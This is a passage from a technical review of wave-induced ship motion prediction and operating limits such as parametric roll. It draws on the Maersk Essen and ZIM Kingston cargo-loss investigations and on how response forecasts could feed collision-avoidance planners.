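| *Real-time Deterministic Prediction of Wave-induced Ship Responses Based on Shorttime Measurements* | Container ship and a scale model | Ship in service and model tests | Short-term | Better than with uncorrected autocorrelation |
| Yu and colleagues | 316 m container ship; 6 and 10 m waves | Motion records, origin unclear | 6 and 10 s | R² from 0.71 to 0.93 |
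| Diez and colleagues | Destroyer; 7 m waves off the stern | Flow simulation | 1 and 3 encounter waves | Best network's error 14% and 35% of typical motion |
| Serr and colleagues | 161 m tanker, stationary, head waves | Simulation and 1:70 model | None: the waves are already known | Peaks about 30% too low in a freak wave |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Box 0.3 m wide; 1.2 s waves | Flow simulation, two-dimensional | 7.7 s | Wave error about 6%, motion error larger |

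The figures in the last column are not a fair way to rank these methods. The CNR study's error is 14 per cent and its forecasts reach further ahead than those of Yu and colleagues, whose best R² of 0.93 corresponds to an error of about 26 per cent. But the CNR figure averages seven quantities, some of which may change slowly and be easy to predict, and its simulated measurements contain no sensor noise. The Golden Arrow figures are for waves and are averaged over each forecast. The tanker study does not predict the waves, which is the hardest part.

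A fair comparison would run several methods on the same voyages and give the error in degrees or metres at fixed times, such as 10, 30 and 60 seconds ahead. *Data Driven Ship Motion Prediction*, from TU Delft, comes closest to this. It trained a neural network on synthetic data, adjusted it with real data and fed it raw radar images and the ship's past motion, without building in wave theory or response functions. On four sets of real data, the network's heave forecasts had correlations of 0.69 to 0.76. At 60 seconds ahead, the best existing method's average correlation across all six motions was 0.14 to 0.31 higher than the network's.

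## How can a ship tell that it is nearing an operating limit?

For most limits, a ship can estimate the risk from the size of its recent motions, because large rolls have a fairly regular statistical relation to ordinary ones. The estimate can cover the next half hour, much longer than any forecast of individual waves, as long as the sea, speed and heading stay the same. This method fails for parametric roll, in which a ship that has rolled gently for hours can pass 30 degrees within minutes. A warning of parametric roll has to be based on the encounter period and the ship's natural roll period. The MASS Code leaves the thresholds for motion alerts to each ship's designers.

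### What the limits are

Roll angle is the easiest limit to measure. On a container ship, the limit often depends on the lashings, the rods that hold the stacks down. Denmark and the World Shipping Council, a trade body for container lines, give an example in *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim guidelines* (2023), a paper they submitted to IMO. The loading program of the Maersk Essen, a 366-metre ship that lost cargo in 2021, allowed 19.18 degrees of roll before the lashings passed their safe working load. Lashings typically break at about twice that load.

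The force on the cargo depends on both the roll angle and how quickly the ship swings back. At the end of a 20-degree roll, gravity pulls a container sideways across the deck at 3.4 metres per second squared. If the container is 30 metres above the axis about which the ship rolls and a full roll takes 24 seconds, the ship's change of direction adds another 0.7. If a full roll takes 12 seconds, it adds 2.9, and the total is about 50 per cent higher at the same angle. A ship therefore needs an acceleration limit as well as a roll-angle limit.

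An accelerometer in the bow can count slamming impacts, but predicting them requires knowing how both the ship and the water under the bow move.

A ship can also lose stability while a wave crest is amidships. The bow and stern sit in the troughs, and because they flare outwards, the hull is narrower at the waterline there, which weakens the force that pushes the ship upright. According to the MCA notice, this can become critical when the wavelength is between 0.6 and 2.3 times the ship's length. Waves from behind are the most dangerous, because the crest stays under the ship for longer. Steep waves from behind can also cause surf-riding, the ride down a wave that comes before broaching.

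Wind and waves can also slow a ship until its rudder can no longer hold the heading. There is usually more warning of this limit, because the autopilot needs larger and larger rudder angles to stay on course and the ship loses speed at the same engine power.

Measures that keep a ship away from one limit can bring it closer to another. Slowing down usually reduces slamming, but it makes the rudder less effective and can lead to parametric roll.

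### From limits to permitted speeds and headings

IMO's 2007 guidance to masters, MSC.1/Circ.1228, which the MCA notice reproduces, converts several of these limits into speeds and headings with short formulas. The master times the waves with a stopwatch and calculates the encounter period from a version of the earlier deep-water relation in knots and seconds:

T_E = 3T_W² / (3T_W + V cos α)

Here T_W is the wave period, V the ship's speed, and α the angle of the waves, which is 0 degrees when they come from straight ahead. The master should avoid any course and speed at which T_E is close to the ship's natural roll period or to half of it.

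For surf-riding, the guidance gives a critical speed of 1.8√L knots when the waves come from straight astern, where L is the ship's length in metres. A 24-metre survey vessel would reach it at about 9 knots and a 135-metre coastal container ship at about 21. The Maersk Essen would reach it only at about 34, so surf-riding is mainly a danger for small or fast vessels. Another rule, for several high waves striking in succession, applies when the waves are longer than 0.8 L, their significant height is more than 0.04 L, and the encounter period is about 1.8 to 3 times the wave period. For the 135-metre ship, the thresholds are a wavelength of 108 metres and a significant height of 5.4 metres.

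Software could easily apply these rules continuously on a ship with no one on the bridge. But IMO wrote them for every type of merchant ship, and it warns that they may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. They don't cover slamming, hull stresses or shallow water. IMO also describes ship-specific software as only "a supporting tool" for the master's decision, and that guidance is difficult to apply when software chooses the course.

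IMO's second-generation intact stability criteria, MSC.1/Circ.1627, assess each ship individually for five ways it can fail in waves. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 7), 3-7 February 2020* (2020) lists these as pure loss of stability, parametric roll, surf-riding and broaching, dead ship condition, and excessive accelerations. A dead ship has lost its power and cannot hold a heading.

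For each of these, designers can start with a simple formula. If the ship fails that check, they can try a more detailed calculation and then a direct simulation of its motions. If it still fails with a particular loading, they can limit it to certain areas, seasons or wave heights, or prepare guidance on which speeds and headings to avoid in each sea state.

To prepare that guidance, they calculate the ship's motions for many combinations of wave height, wave period, speed and heading, and rule out those in which the ship is too likely to exceed a limit. The crew or a program on board then looks up the current sea conditions and gets a diagram of the permitted courses and speeds. The criteria are still interim guidelines. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297* says it is uncertain when the criteria will enter the main stability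 code and unclear whether they will cover existing ships.

### How motion statistics become a warning

A ship can make a similar estimate from its own measured roll. Suppose the roll has a standard deviation, σ, of 5 degrees, which means that the ship is within 5 degrees of upright about two-thirds of the time. The chance that any one cycle exceeds an angle x is

p = exp(−x² / 2σ²)

For 15 degrees this is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. Half an hour of 10-second rolls contains 180 cycles, so the chance of at least one roll past 15 degrees is

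1 − (1 − 0.0111)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.87

With a standard deviation of 3.5 degrees, the chance is only about 2 per cent. If roll grows in proportion to wave height, a rise in the waves from 2.1 to 3 metres is enough to take the ship from the lower risk to the higher one.

The same formula can set the threshold for an alarm. To keep the chance of reaching the roll limit below 5 per cent over the next half hour, the alarm should sound when the standard deviation of roll passes 3.7 degrees. The largest roll in half an hour would then typically be about 12 degrees, so the alarm would usually sound before the ship reached its limit.

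The calculation assumes that the roll follows a bell curve and has one dominant period, that each cycle is independent of the last, and that the sea, speed and heading stay the same. The cycles are clearly not independent on a lightly damped ship, because large rolls come in groups. The 5-degree example averages two rolls past 15 degrees in half an hour. If they always came in pairs, the chance of seeing any in that time would be 63 per cent instead of 87.

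Measuring the standard deviation is a bigger problem. With the 5 per cent roll damping assumed in the previous section, an estimate from ten minutes of 10-second rolls would typically be about 12 per cent too high or too low, even with a perfect sensor. The chance of passing 15 degrees is 50 per cent if the true standard deviation is 4.5 degrees instead of 5, and 99 per cent if it is 5.5.

For a heading the ship has not yet tried, a program calculates σ² by multiplying the wave energy at each frequency by the square of the ship's response function and adding up the results. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of calculation at sea in *Assessing the Ship Motion Prediction Capabilities of the Open-Source Model NEMOH*. They combined response functions, which NEMOH calculates from the shape of the hull, with radar wave measurements from the Akademik Tryoshnikov, a 134-metre research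 ship that sailed around Antarctica in 2016 and 2017, in waves of up to about 6 metres.

The correlation between the predicted and measured σ² over 20-minute windows was 0.89 for heave, 0.80 for pitch and 0.63 for roll. These figures reflect only how well the calculation distinguished rough periods from calm ones, so they are not comparable with the wave-by-wave correlations in the previous section. The roll predictions had a scatter index of 0.84, which normally means a typical error of 84 per cent of the average value. The predictions tended to be too high when rolling was mild and too low when it was severe.

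Errors of that size can make a warning useless. A program that predicts half the true σ² calculates a standard deviation of 3.5 degrees instead of 5, and so gives a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees when the true chance is 87 per cent.

Some of the error in the study came from missing information. The researchers had no design drawings and did not know the ship's loading, so they used the hull of a similar ship and adjusted its roll and pitch properties to fit about 10 per cent of the data. A ship's owner would have better information about the design but might still have the loading wrong. The waves were measured at the same time as the motions, so the study tested the calculation of the ship's motions but not a forecast of the sea.

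### How parametric roll builds up

Parametric roll makes a ship's ordinary rolls a poor guide to its extreme ones. It begins when waves passing along the hull change the ship's stability. A crest amidships weakens the force that rights the ship, and a trough amidships strengthens it. If the ship meets two waves during each roll, this force can be weak as the ship leans away from upright and strong as it swings back. The ship then leans further, returns harder and rolls further to the other side. Waves from straight ahead can cause this even though they do not push the ship sideways.

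A simple equation for the roll angle φ is

φ″ + 2ζω₀φ′ + ω₀²(1 + h cos ωₑt) φ = 0

where ω₀ is the natural roll frequency, ωₑ the encounter frequency, ζ the damping, and h the fraction by which the ship's stability rises and falls. When ωₑ is twice ω₀, the roll grows only if h is more than 4ζ. With 5 per cent damping, the stability has to vary by more than 20 per cent either side of its average. Below that threshold, any small roll dies out, so a calm roll record gives little warning.

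If the stability varies by 40 per cent, each roll is about 37 per cent larger than the last. A 2-degree roll then grows to 20 degrees in a little over seven cycles, or about three minutes for a ship with a natural roll period of 24 seconds.

Suppose this ship is heading at 14 knots into 14-second waves, which are about 306 metres long, roughly the length of a large container ship. It meets a wave every 10.5 seconds, which is its encounter period. The bow starts slamming, so the master slows to 7 knots. This lengthens the encounter period to 12 seconds, half the ship's natural roll period. The table gives the encounter period in seconds for other speeds and headings.

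| Speed | Waves from ahead | 45° off the bow | 60° off the bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 knots | 9.8 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| 14 knots | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 10 knots | 11.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| 7 knots | 12.0 | 12.5 | 12.9 |

Turning away from the waves can therefore have the same effect as slowing down. The match doesn't have to be exact. With 40 per cent variation in stability and 5 per cent damping, the roll grows at any encounter period from about 11 to 13.1 seconds, or at speeds of about 3 to 11 knots in head waves. Only the three shortest periods in the table are outside that range. In a real sea, the period and height vary from wave to wave, so the rolling may start when a group of suitable waves arrives and stop when the group has passed.

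The dangerous speed also depends heavily on the ship's loading. If GM is 44 per cent higher than the crew believes, which is within the error that ClassNK warns of, the natural roll period is 20 seconds instead of 24. The encounter period to avoid is then 10 seconds, which the ship reaches at 17 knots. A program with the wrong GM could therefore advise the master to increase to a dangerous speed.

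An alarm for these conditions could use the ship's own motions instead of a wave radar. A ship usually pitches at the encounter period, so a motion sensor can measure that period directly, and the roll record gives some idea of the natural roll period. The alarm could sound when the encounter period is close to half the natural roll period. It would often be false, though, because the periods can have this ratio when the waves are too low or too short to start the rolling.

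### What two crews could have known

The Maersk Essen was crossing the Pacific from Xiamen to Los Angeles in January 2021, with waves coming from behind on its port side. *Marine accident report on MAERSK ESSEN's loss of cargo* (2022), by Denmark's accident investigation board (DMAIB), reconstructs the morning of 16 January. At about 6:00 the ship took a few slow rolls of 15 degrees to each side, which woke some of the crew. The chief officer saw no change in the sea and thought no more of it. At 8:04 the ship rolled 15 degrees again, and the officer on watch turned the ship 2 or 3 degrees to starboard and called the master.

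Three minutes later the rolling returned and grew with each cycle. The officer made another turn of 2 or 3 degrees, and the rolling stopped after two minutes. The master reached the bridge 15 seconds too late to see the rolling. The ship lost 689 containers, and another 258 were damaged. Denmark and WSC put the largest roll at more than 30 degrees.

The weather gave little warning of the heavy rolling. Four days earlier the ship had moved easily through a gale and waves of 5 to 7 metres. On the morning of the accident the wind was lighter, and the swell was 6 to 8 metres high but very long, with a period of 15 to 18 seconds. If the ship was making its planned 11 knots with the swell 45 degrees off the stern, IMO's formula gives an encounter period of 18 to 21 seconds. The crew could have compared that with half the ship's natural roll period. A turn of 2 or 3 degrees would have changed the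 encounter period by only about 1 per cent. The heavy rolling did not return after the master turned about 40 degrees and increased speed.

The crew's best warning came at 6:00, two hours before the loss, when the ship rolled 15 degrees, nearly four-fifths of the lashing limit. Even a simple roll alarm could have prompted a larger change of course. According to DMAIB's conclusions, as reprinted by Maritime Cyprus, the crew considered parametric rolling rare, but the conditions that trigger it were not rare for this type of ship in that area. Three years earlier, another container ship on the same route had unexpectedly rolled 20 degrees to each side and lost 137 containers, according to *Loss of cargo containers overboard from container ship CMA CGM G. Washington* (2020), by the UK's accident investigators, MAIB. *Rolling risk* (Linington, 2022) reports that the Danish board urged companies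 and authorities to develop more reliable warning tools for ships.

The crew of the ZIM Kingston, a 260-metre container ship, had less evidence that it was nearing a limit. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the ship was drifting off British Columbia in October 2021 while it waited for a berth, with its bow towards waves of 5 to 6 metres. The master watched it during a first drift of about four hours, and it never rolled more than 10 degrees. Other container ships were holding nearby. An anchorage became free that afternoon, but the ship had been drifting better than expected and the master stayed out. At about 22:29, on the third drift, the ship rolled to 36 degrees. The heavy rolling lasted a minute and a half, and the ship lost 109 containers.

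The exceedance formula would have been badly wrong here, because the motion that led to the loss had a different cause from the motion the master had been watching. Four hours of rolls lasting about 22 seconds each is about 640 cycles. If the largest roll was 10 degrees, the standard deviation was probably about 2.8 degrees, and the formula gives a 36-degree roll a chance of about one in 10³⁶ per cycle.

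The board had a scale model of the ship tested in a basin. The model developed parametric roll both when drifting and when under way, and in significant wave heights as low as 2.6 metres. A ship with a fixed wave-height limit of 3 metres could therefore roll this way without exceeding it. The board criticises IMO's 2007 guidance for treating parametric roll as a heavy-weather problem, and the ship's owner for giving the crew no procedures or tools to assess the risk. Because it may be impossible to stop the rolling in time once it starts, the board wants crews to watch for the conditions that cause it.

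From 1 January 2026, new container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tons or more must carry electronic inclinometers. The ZIM Kingston had an analogue inclinometer. A digital roll record makes an automatic alarm easier to fit, but the alarm would not have warned this crew unless its software also used the encounter period.

### Would the newer criteria have caught it?

Denmark and WSC applied the parametric-roll check in the second-generation criteria to the Maersk Essen as it was loaded on the day of the accident. The ship passed in a program that models only roll but failed in one that models all six motions. A simpler check should be more cautious, so it should not pass a ship that a more detailed one fails.

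The two submitters raise several concerns about the check beyond the choice of software. It counts a roll as a failure at 25 degrees, but the ship's lashings allowed only 19.18 degrees. It weights the results by how common each sea is in the North Atlantic, where the long swell that the ship met in the Pacific is rare. It also treats each type of failure separately, although Stefan Krüger of the Technical University of Hamburg concluded that parametric roll and loss of stability on a crest had combined in this accident.

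The choice of 25 degrees may be reasonable if the aim is to prevent capsizing. Denmark and WSC argue that a large container ship would probably lose much of its deck cargo before capsizing, which would make it more stable. They ask IMO to say whether the criteria should also protect the cargo. Until IMO decides, a ship could meet the criteria and still need a much lower roll limit in its own documents.

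### Can a neural network learn the rare large rolls?

del Águila Ferrandis (2026), in *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave-Vessel Time Series*, trained an LSTM network to reproduce parametric roll without giving it an equation for the ship. The data came from a detailed flow simulation of a naval hull at 30 knots, with waves at 30 degrees to its length. There were 49 runs in each of three sea states, with significant wave heights of 3.5, 5.1 and 10.7 metres. The network trained on 40 runs from each sea state, and the other nine were for testing.

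In the two milder seas, the simulated roll angles roughly followed a bell curve. In the roughest, parametric roll produced many more large angles than a bell curve would. Although the network received only the recent wave heights, with no label for the sea state, it reproduced the timing of the large rolls and much of the change in the distribution of roll angles. But it consistently underpredicted the size of the motions, and the error was greatest for roll in the roughest sea, where an underestimate is most dangerous.

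Part of the difficulty comes from how a network trains. The usual method minimises the average squared error, and large rolls are so rare that they contribute little to the average. The study also tried a weighted version, which multiplies each squared error by

w = 1 + β(Y/σ_Y)²

where Y is the true roll, σ_Y its standard deviation and β a chosen constant. If β is 1, an error on a roll of three standard deviations counts ten times as much as one when the ship is upright. A third method gives large responses exponentially more weight. Both could match the extreme rolls better at some cost in average accuracy, and del Águila Ferrandis considers the weighted squared error the best compromise.

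The network calculates the ship's current motion from the waves up to that moment. To warn of a large roll two minutes ahead, it would need a forecast of the waves over those two minutes, and a radar forecast would introduce errors. The simulations were also short, with slightly more than an hour per sea state, split into runs of about 73 seconds. The nine test runs in the roughest sea therefore contain only about 11 minutes of rolling, or some 55 cycles, all at one speed and heading. That is far too few cycles to estimate how often the network would miss a dangerous roll.

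## Would response forecasts improve collision avoidance?

In most encounters at sea, a forecast of the ship's own motion would probably not change what an avoidance system does. The ships detect each other miles apart, and an early turn leaves a large margin for error. The forecast matters more when a ship has to act late, or when the waves make some headings dangerous. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulation.

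### How an avoidance system chooses a manoeuvre

An avoidance system first tracks nearby ships. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors it can use. Ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), but a crew can switch it off or send false signals. Radar has a long range but picks up clutter from waves and rain. Cameras show what kind of ship is approaching but work poorly in haze, and lidar is precise only at fairly short range.

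The system then predicts where each ship will go, usually by assuming that it keeps its course and speed. If p is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v its relative velocity, the time until the closest point of approach and the distance at that point are

t = −(p · v) / |v|²  and  d = |p + v t|

In an invented example, a ship heads north at 20 knots. Another ship, 2 nautical miles further north and 1.5 to the east, heads west at 15 knots. They will collide in six minutes. The first ship has the other on its starboard side, so under COLREG it has to give way and should avoid crossing ahead.

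Next, the system generates candidate manoeuvres and predicts its own ship's track for each one. If the ship could turn instantly, a 30-degree turn to starboard would take it 0.8 miles behind the other ship, and a 60-degree turn 1.5 miles. A turn to port would break the rule against crossing ahead. If the system requires a distance of at least 1 mile, it discards the port turn and the 30-degree turn and sends the 60-degree turn to the autopilot. It repeats the calculation a few seconds later with new measurements.

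COLREG states some rules loosely, but software needs exact versions of them. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) treats an encounter as head-on if a collision is possible within a set time, the other ship is in a sector ahead, and the two headings are within about 5 or 10 degrees of being opposite.

### Scenario-based model predictive control

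In model predictive control, a program predicts what different commands would do over a limited horizon, carries out the beginning of the best plan, and then plans again. Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez described a scenario-based version for ships in 2016 that compares a short list of manoeuvres instead of searching through every possible rudder movement. The list might contain 13 courses, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in 15-degree steps, each at three speeds. The program simulates the ship's track for each of these 39 candidates.

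In simplified form, the cost of a candidate is

J = max(C R + κ μ) + f + g

The maximum covers every other ship and every moment of the forecast. R is the collision risk:

R = (D/d)⁴ / t when d is less than D, and 0 otherwise

In this formula, d is the predicted distance to the other ship, D is the distance the system tries to keep, and t is the time from now to the predicted moment. The designers choose the powers. With D at 1 mile, the distance part of R is 2.6 for a ship passing at 0.79 miles and 16 for one passing at 0.5 miles. C grows with the square of the two ships' relative speed, because a faster collision does more damage. If the manoeuvre would break COLREG, μ is 1 and adds a penalty of κ; otherwise μ is 0. The term f grows with the size of the course or speed change. It also grows when the program departs from its previous choice, which keeps the ship from switching back and forth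 between two plans. The term g penalises tracks that run close to land or shallow water.

The simulation enforces most of the constraints by making the predicted track follow the equations of a manoeuvring model and keeping the rudder and engine within their limits. Collisions and COLREG breaches are penalised in the cost function rather than banned outright, so the program can still pick the least bad manoeuvre when every candidate breaks a rule.

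The program can also test each candidate against several things the other ship might do, such as hold its course, turn to port or turn to starboard. With three possibilities, 39 candidates become 117 scenarios. At the speed of the SAMMON simulator described earlier, 117 ten-minute forecasts would take about a minute, which is too slow for a system that replans every few seconds. Such a system would need a simpler ship model, shorter forecasts or more computing power.

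A response forecast would fit easily into this method. Better coefficients would improve the simulated tracks, and designers could add a term to the cost function for the chance that the ship exceeds a roll limit. That term would help meet the MASS Code's provision that an avoiding action should not create another intolerable risk.

Suppose the ship in the crossing example has 9-second waves on its port side and a natural roll period of 25 seconds. On its present course, it meets a wave every 9 seconds. After the 60-degree turn, the waves come from 30 degrees off the stern, as in the earlier stern-sea example, and the ship rolls in step with them. The 30-degree turn gives a harmless encounter period of 14 seconds but takes the ship too close to the other ship. A program that could predict this might turn the ship 90 degrees, past the dangerous heading. Or it might combine the 60-degree turn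 with a speed of 15 knots, which gives an encounter period of 17 seconds and still passes 1.5 miles away, if the ship can slow down in time.

The forecast could also make the ship act earlier. To pass 1 mile from the other ship, it has to begin the 60-degree turn when they are 1.7 miles apart, or the 30-degree turn when they are 3.2 miles apart. A ship that can't safely turn 60 degrees therefore has to decide about three and a half minutes sooner.

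### Velocity obstacles and learned methods

Velocity-obstacle methods do without simulated tracks. For each nearby ship, the program works out every velocity that would lead to a collision if both ships then held their course and speed. On a chart of possible velocities, these form a cone. The program picks the velocity outside all the cones that is closest to the one it wants:

minimise |v − v_ref| subject to A v ≤ b

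Each row of A and b defines a straight boundary. Some come from the cones, on the side that COLREG requires, and others from the ship's maximum speed.

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that uses this method. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues developed the planner at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which supported the work. It widens the cones to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and velocity, and covers shallow areas with circles that it treats as fixed obstacles. In a simulated head-on encounter, the ships passed 552 metres apart. When a second ship crossed at the same time, the smallest distance was 597 metres. The planner chose each velocity in less than 6 milliseconds.

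The planner does not model waves or stability limits. It accounts for the ship's response only by capping how much the velocity may change in each tenth of a second. In the head-on test, the ships closed at 20 metres a second, so they would have come 600 metres closer during a 30-second steering lag. If no velocity satisfies all the boundaries, the planner commands the ship to stop, which a large ship can't do quickly.

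Learned methods train a neural network on simulated encounters, rewarding it for arriving safely and following COLREG. The network may learn to turn early if the simulated ship responds slowly, but it learns only how that ship responds with that loading. Patil and colleagues also note that these methods need a lot of training data and that a network's choice of manoeuvre is hard to explain.

Many of the simulators are simple. In Krasowski and colleagues' simulator, a ship changes its turn rate instantly. They tested their rule-following ships in 4,049 critical scenarios and found no collisions when every ship used their model. They left out the rule on last-minute manoeuvres because no ship needs it if all the others obey the remaining rules. That is reasonable for simulating normal traffic, but it excludes the encounters in which a ship's own response matters most.

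### What does a 30-second lag cost?

In a long turn, the ship in the Nomoto example stays about 30 seconds behind one that responds instantly. Two ships approaching head-on at a combined speed of 24 knots get about 370 metres closer in that time.

The lag has a smaller effect on how closely the ships pass. If each ship makes 12 knots and one turns 30 degrees, starting the turn when they are 370 metres closer together reduces the passing distance by about 95 metres. That is 7 per cent of the planned passing distance of about 1,440 metres if the turn was due to begin 3 miles away, and 40 per cent of the planned 240 metres if it was due to begin half a mile away.

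A system could correct most of this error without a live forecast by always ordering the turn 30 seconds early. A forecast improves on this only if the ship responds differently than usual, for example because of shallow water or a different cargo.

### The last moment at which a turn still works

COLREG makes the timing hardest for the *stand-on* ship, which has the right of way. At long range either ship may manoeuvre freely. Once there is a risk of collision, the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed. It may act when the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rules give no distances for these stages. Rymarz (2007), in *The Determination of a Minimum Critical Distance for Avoiding Action*, argues that the officer on watch should know the minimum distance for each kind of approach.

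The car carrier Baltic Ace sank after colliding with the container ship Corvus J in December 2012. According to a commentary cited in *Towards the assessment of a critical distance between two encountering ships in open waters* (Montewka and Krata, 2014), the Corvus J failed to give way and the Baltic Ace acted too late.

Their method calculates the smallest distance at which one ship can still prevent a collision by turning. In later versions, a program starts with the two ships touching and moves both backwards along their tracks in small steps. At each step it tests whether a turn from there would keep them apart, and it stops as soon as one would. Repeating this for ships approaching from every direction gives a boundary around the turning ship.

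Gil, Montewka and colleagues (2020), in *Determination of the dynamic critical maneuvering area in an encounter*, drew these boundaries for two simulated cruise ships, 327 and 238 metres long, in calm water. They varied the ship's rudder angle and the other ship's speed. The table gives the area inside each boundary relative to the smallest in its group.

| What changed | 327 m ship | 238 m ship |
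|---|---|---|
| Rudder at 35° | 1 | 1 |
| Rudder at 25° | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Rudder at 15° | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Rudder at 5° | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| Other ship at 12 knots | 1 | 1 |
| Other ship at 16 knots | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| Other ship at 20 knots | 3.78 | 3.68 |

Reducing the rudder angle from 35 to 5 degrees increases the typical distance by only about a third, because area grows with the square of distance. The other ship's speed has a larger effect, but radar can measure it, so it need not add much uncertainty. In one crossing encounter, the critical distance for the larger ship ranged from 1 to 3.9 miles, depending on the rudder angle and both ships' speeds.

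### Heel and waves in the critical distance

A hard turn makes a ship heel. For a steady turn, the angle φ is roughly

tan φ = v² h / (g r GM)

where v is the ship's speed, r the radius of the turn, and h the height of the centre of gravity above the point where the water pushes sideways on the hull. At 8 metres a second on a 400-metre radius, with h at 10 metres and GM at 1 metre, the ship heels about 9 degrees. With GM at half a metre, it heels 18.

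*Turning maneuver as a potential cause of the next stability failure mode* points out that the only formal stability limit for turning, a heel of 10 degrees, applies only to passenger ships. The check also uses a static balance of forces, which ignores dynamic effects such as waves rolling the ship while it turns.

Gil, Montewka and colleagues (2019), in *Ship stability-related effects on a critical distance of collision evasive action*, added waves and loading. They simulated 1,872 tracks of a 262-metre container ship at 20 knots, with two heights of its centre of gravity and waves of 3, 7.1 and 13 metres. They rejected every track on which the ship rolled more than 20 degrees. The ship exceeded that limit only in the 13-metre waves, on 174 tracks with the lower centre of gravity, more than half of those simulated for that combination, and on three with the higher one.

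The heel formula would suggest the opposite. The lower centre of gravity raises GM by 3 metres and shortens the natural roll period, probably bringing it closer to the encounter period of the waves. Gil and colleagues also found that the waves caused most of the rolling, not the turn. The ship sometimes exceeded the limit with 20 degrees of rudder but not with 25 or 30. They simulated each case only three times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

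With the 13-metre waves at 45 degrees to the ship, the lower centre of gravity limited the rudder to 5 degrees for a port turn and 15 degrees for a starboard turn. The higher centre of gravity allowed the full 30 degrees in both directions. Gil and colleagues plot the critical distances but don't state how much they changed. If the effect is similar to that for the cruise ships in the table, a 15-degree limit would enlarge the critical area only slightly, and a 5-degree limit would nearly double it.

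*A Ship Domain-Based Method of Determining Action Distances for Evasive Manoeuvres* (Szlapczynski, Krata and Szlapczynska, 2018) gives the clearest figures for distance. It simulates a 158-metre ferry travelling at 17 knots while another ship approaches from its port side at 18 knots and fails to give way. The ferry had to keep the other ship outside an oval safety zone. In a gale, the program also excluded courses on which the ferry might roll in resonance or meet several high waves in a row.

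In one case, these limits meant the ferry could turn no more than about 50 degrees to starboard or 70 to port. It had to act nearly 2.5 miles away, compared with about 1.5 when the waves came from a harmless direction. In another case, it could turn only to starboard, by up to about 70 degrees, and the distance rose from 2 miles to about 4. If the ships close at 25 knots, 2 extra miles mean acting nearly five minutes earlier.

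These were unfavourable cases, for particular wave directions and for ships approaching from a narrow range of bearings. With waves from 335 degrees the ferry had to act 3 to 3.5 miles away, but with waves from 350 degrees the distance was much smaller. An error of 15 degrees in the measured wave direction could therefore change the distance at which the ferry must act.

Szlapczynski and colleagues used IMO's 2007 formulas for masters to decide which courses to bar, because fully simulating every sea would have taken too long. Those formulas may have barred some turns that the ferry could have made safely. Gil and colleagues simulated rolling directly and found no roll above 20 degrees in 7.1-metre waves, though for a much larger ship. Resonant rolling also takes several cycles to build up, so a ship might be able to hold a bad heading for a minute or two while it avoids a collision. A good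 forecast of the ship's own response could therefore shorten the critical distance in some seas and lengthen it in others.

### Adding an operating limit to a planner

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, describe a planner that seems well suited to including such limits, although it doesn't yet do so. It builds a tree of possible paths outwards from the ship. At points along each branch, a Bayesian belief network, which links causes to outcomes through probabilities, scores the risk of collision and grounding from 0 to 1. The planner combines the scores as

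r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding)

and rejects any branch on which r exceeds 0.15.

The network has a branch for environmental conditions, but the simulation's measured inputs cover only other ships, traffic, depth and the shore, not waves or limits on the ship's motion. The simulated vessel, based on the Gunnerus, enters the harbour of Kristiansund at a constant 3 metres a second along straight segments. Gezer and colleagues assume that the vessel can stop and turn on the spot, and that other ships hold their course and speed. Their planner also doesn't apply COLREG, so it may pass another ship on the wrong side.

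A roll limit could be a third hazard in the formula. If the collision and grounding scores are 0.05 and 0.04, r is 0.09 and the planner accepts the branch. A rolling score of 0.10 would raise r to 0.18, and the planner would have to look for another heading. The planner already uses each branch's heading and arrival time, and a forecast of motion statistics would need both.

Each plan has to be ready in about 17 seconds, which is enough time for roughly 88,000 risk calculations at 0.19 milliseconds each. Running a detailed simulation of the ship for every calculation would take far too long. A table of expected rolling for each heading and speed, which the program recalculates whenever the sea changes, would be fast enough.

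### Is the other ship the bigger problem?

Uncertainty about the other ship's intentions usually causes more error than the forecast of own ship's response. For a ship travelling at 5 metres a second, a 20 per cent error in the steering gain K puts it roughly 35 metres off its predicted track after a 60-degree turn. If another ship at the same speed unexpectedly changes course by 20 degrees, it is about 200 metres from its predicted position after two minutes and 625 metres after six. A uniform current matters less for collision avoidance than for forecasting position over the seabed, because it carries both ships equally.

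A better model of one's own ship does not reduce uncertainty about what other ships intend to do. Gezer and colleagues cite full-scale experiments in confined waters by Tengesdal and colleagues in 2024 on awareness of other ships' intentions, and for ordinary traffic that seems the more useful problem to work on. But in the last half-minute before a possible collision, how quickly one's own ship turns matters most, because the other ship's momentum keeps it near its old track whatever its crew orders.

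COLREG also reduces the need for precise forecasts. Rule 8 calls for action "in good time" and a course change large enough for the other ship to notice. Gil and colleagues say that navigators take this to mean a turn of at least 30 degrees, and in some conditions 60 or 90. When a ship turns this far while still several miles from the other, there is little benefit in forecasting its track to within 50 metres.

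In heavy weather, however, the waves may rule out the large turn that COLREG favours. The ship can then start a smaller turn earlier, although the other ship may not notice it. A stand-on ship has less freedom to start early because it must hold its course until the other ship is clearly failing to give way. Slowing down is a poor substitute for turning. Szlapczynski and colleagues' ferry took more than ten minutes to slow from 17 knots to 4, and the change would be hard to see on another ship's radar.

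Most encounters probably take place in moderate seas, where wave limits would rule out few turns. None of these studies measures how often ships meet in gales, so they can't show how many collisions a forecast might prevent. But a forecast might also be useful in much lower waves. The ZIM Kingston tests showed that parametric roll can develop in them, and an avoiding turn could bring it on.

The forecast seems most likely to change the choice in three kinds of encounter:

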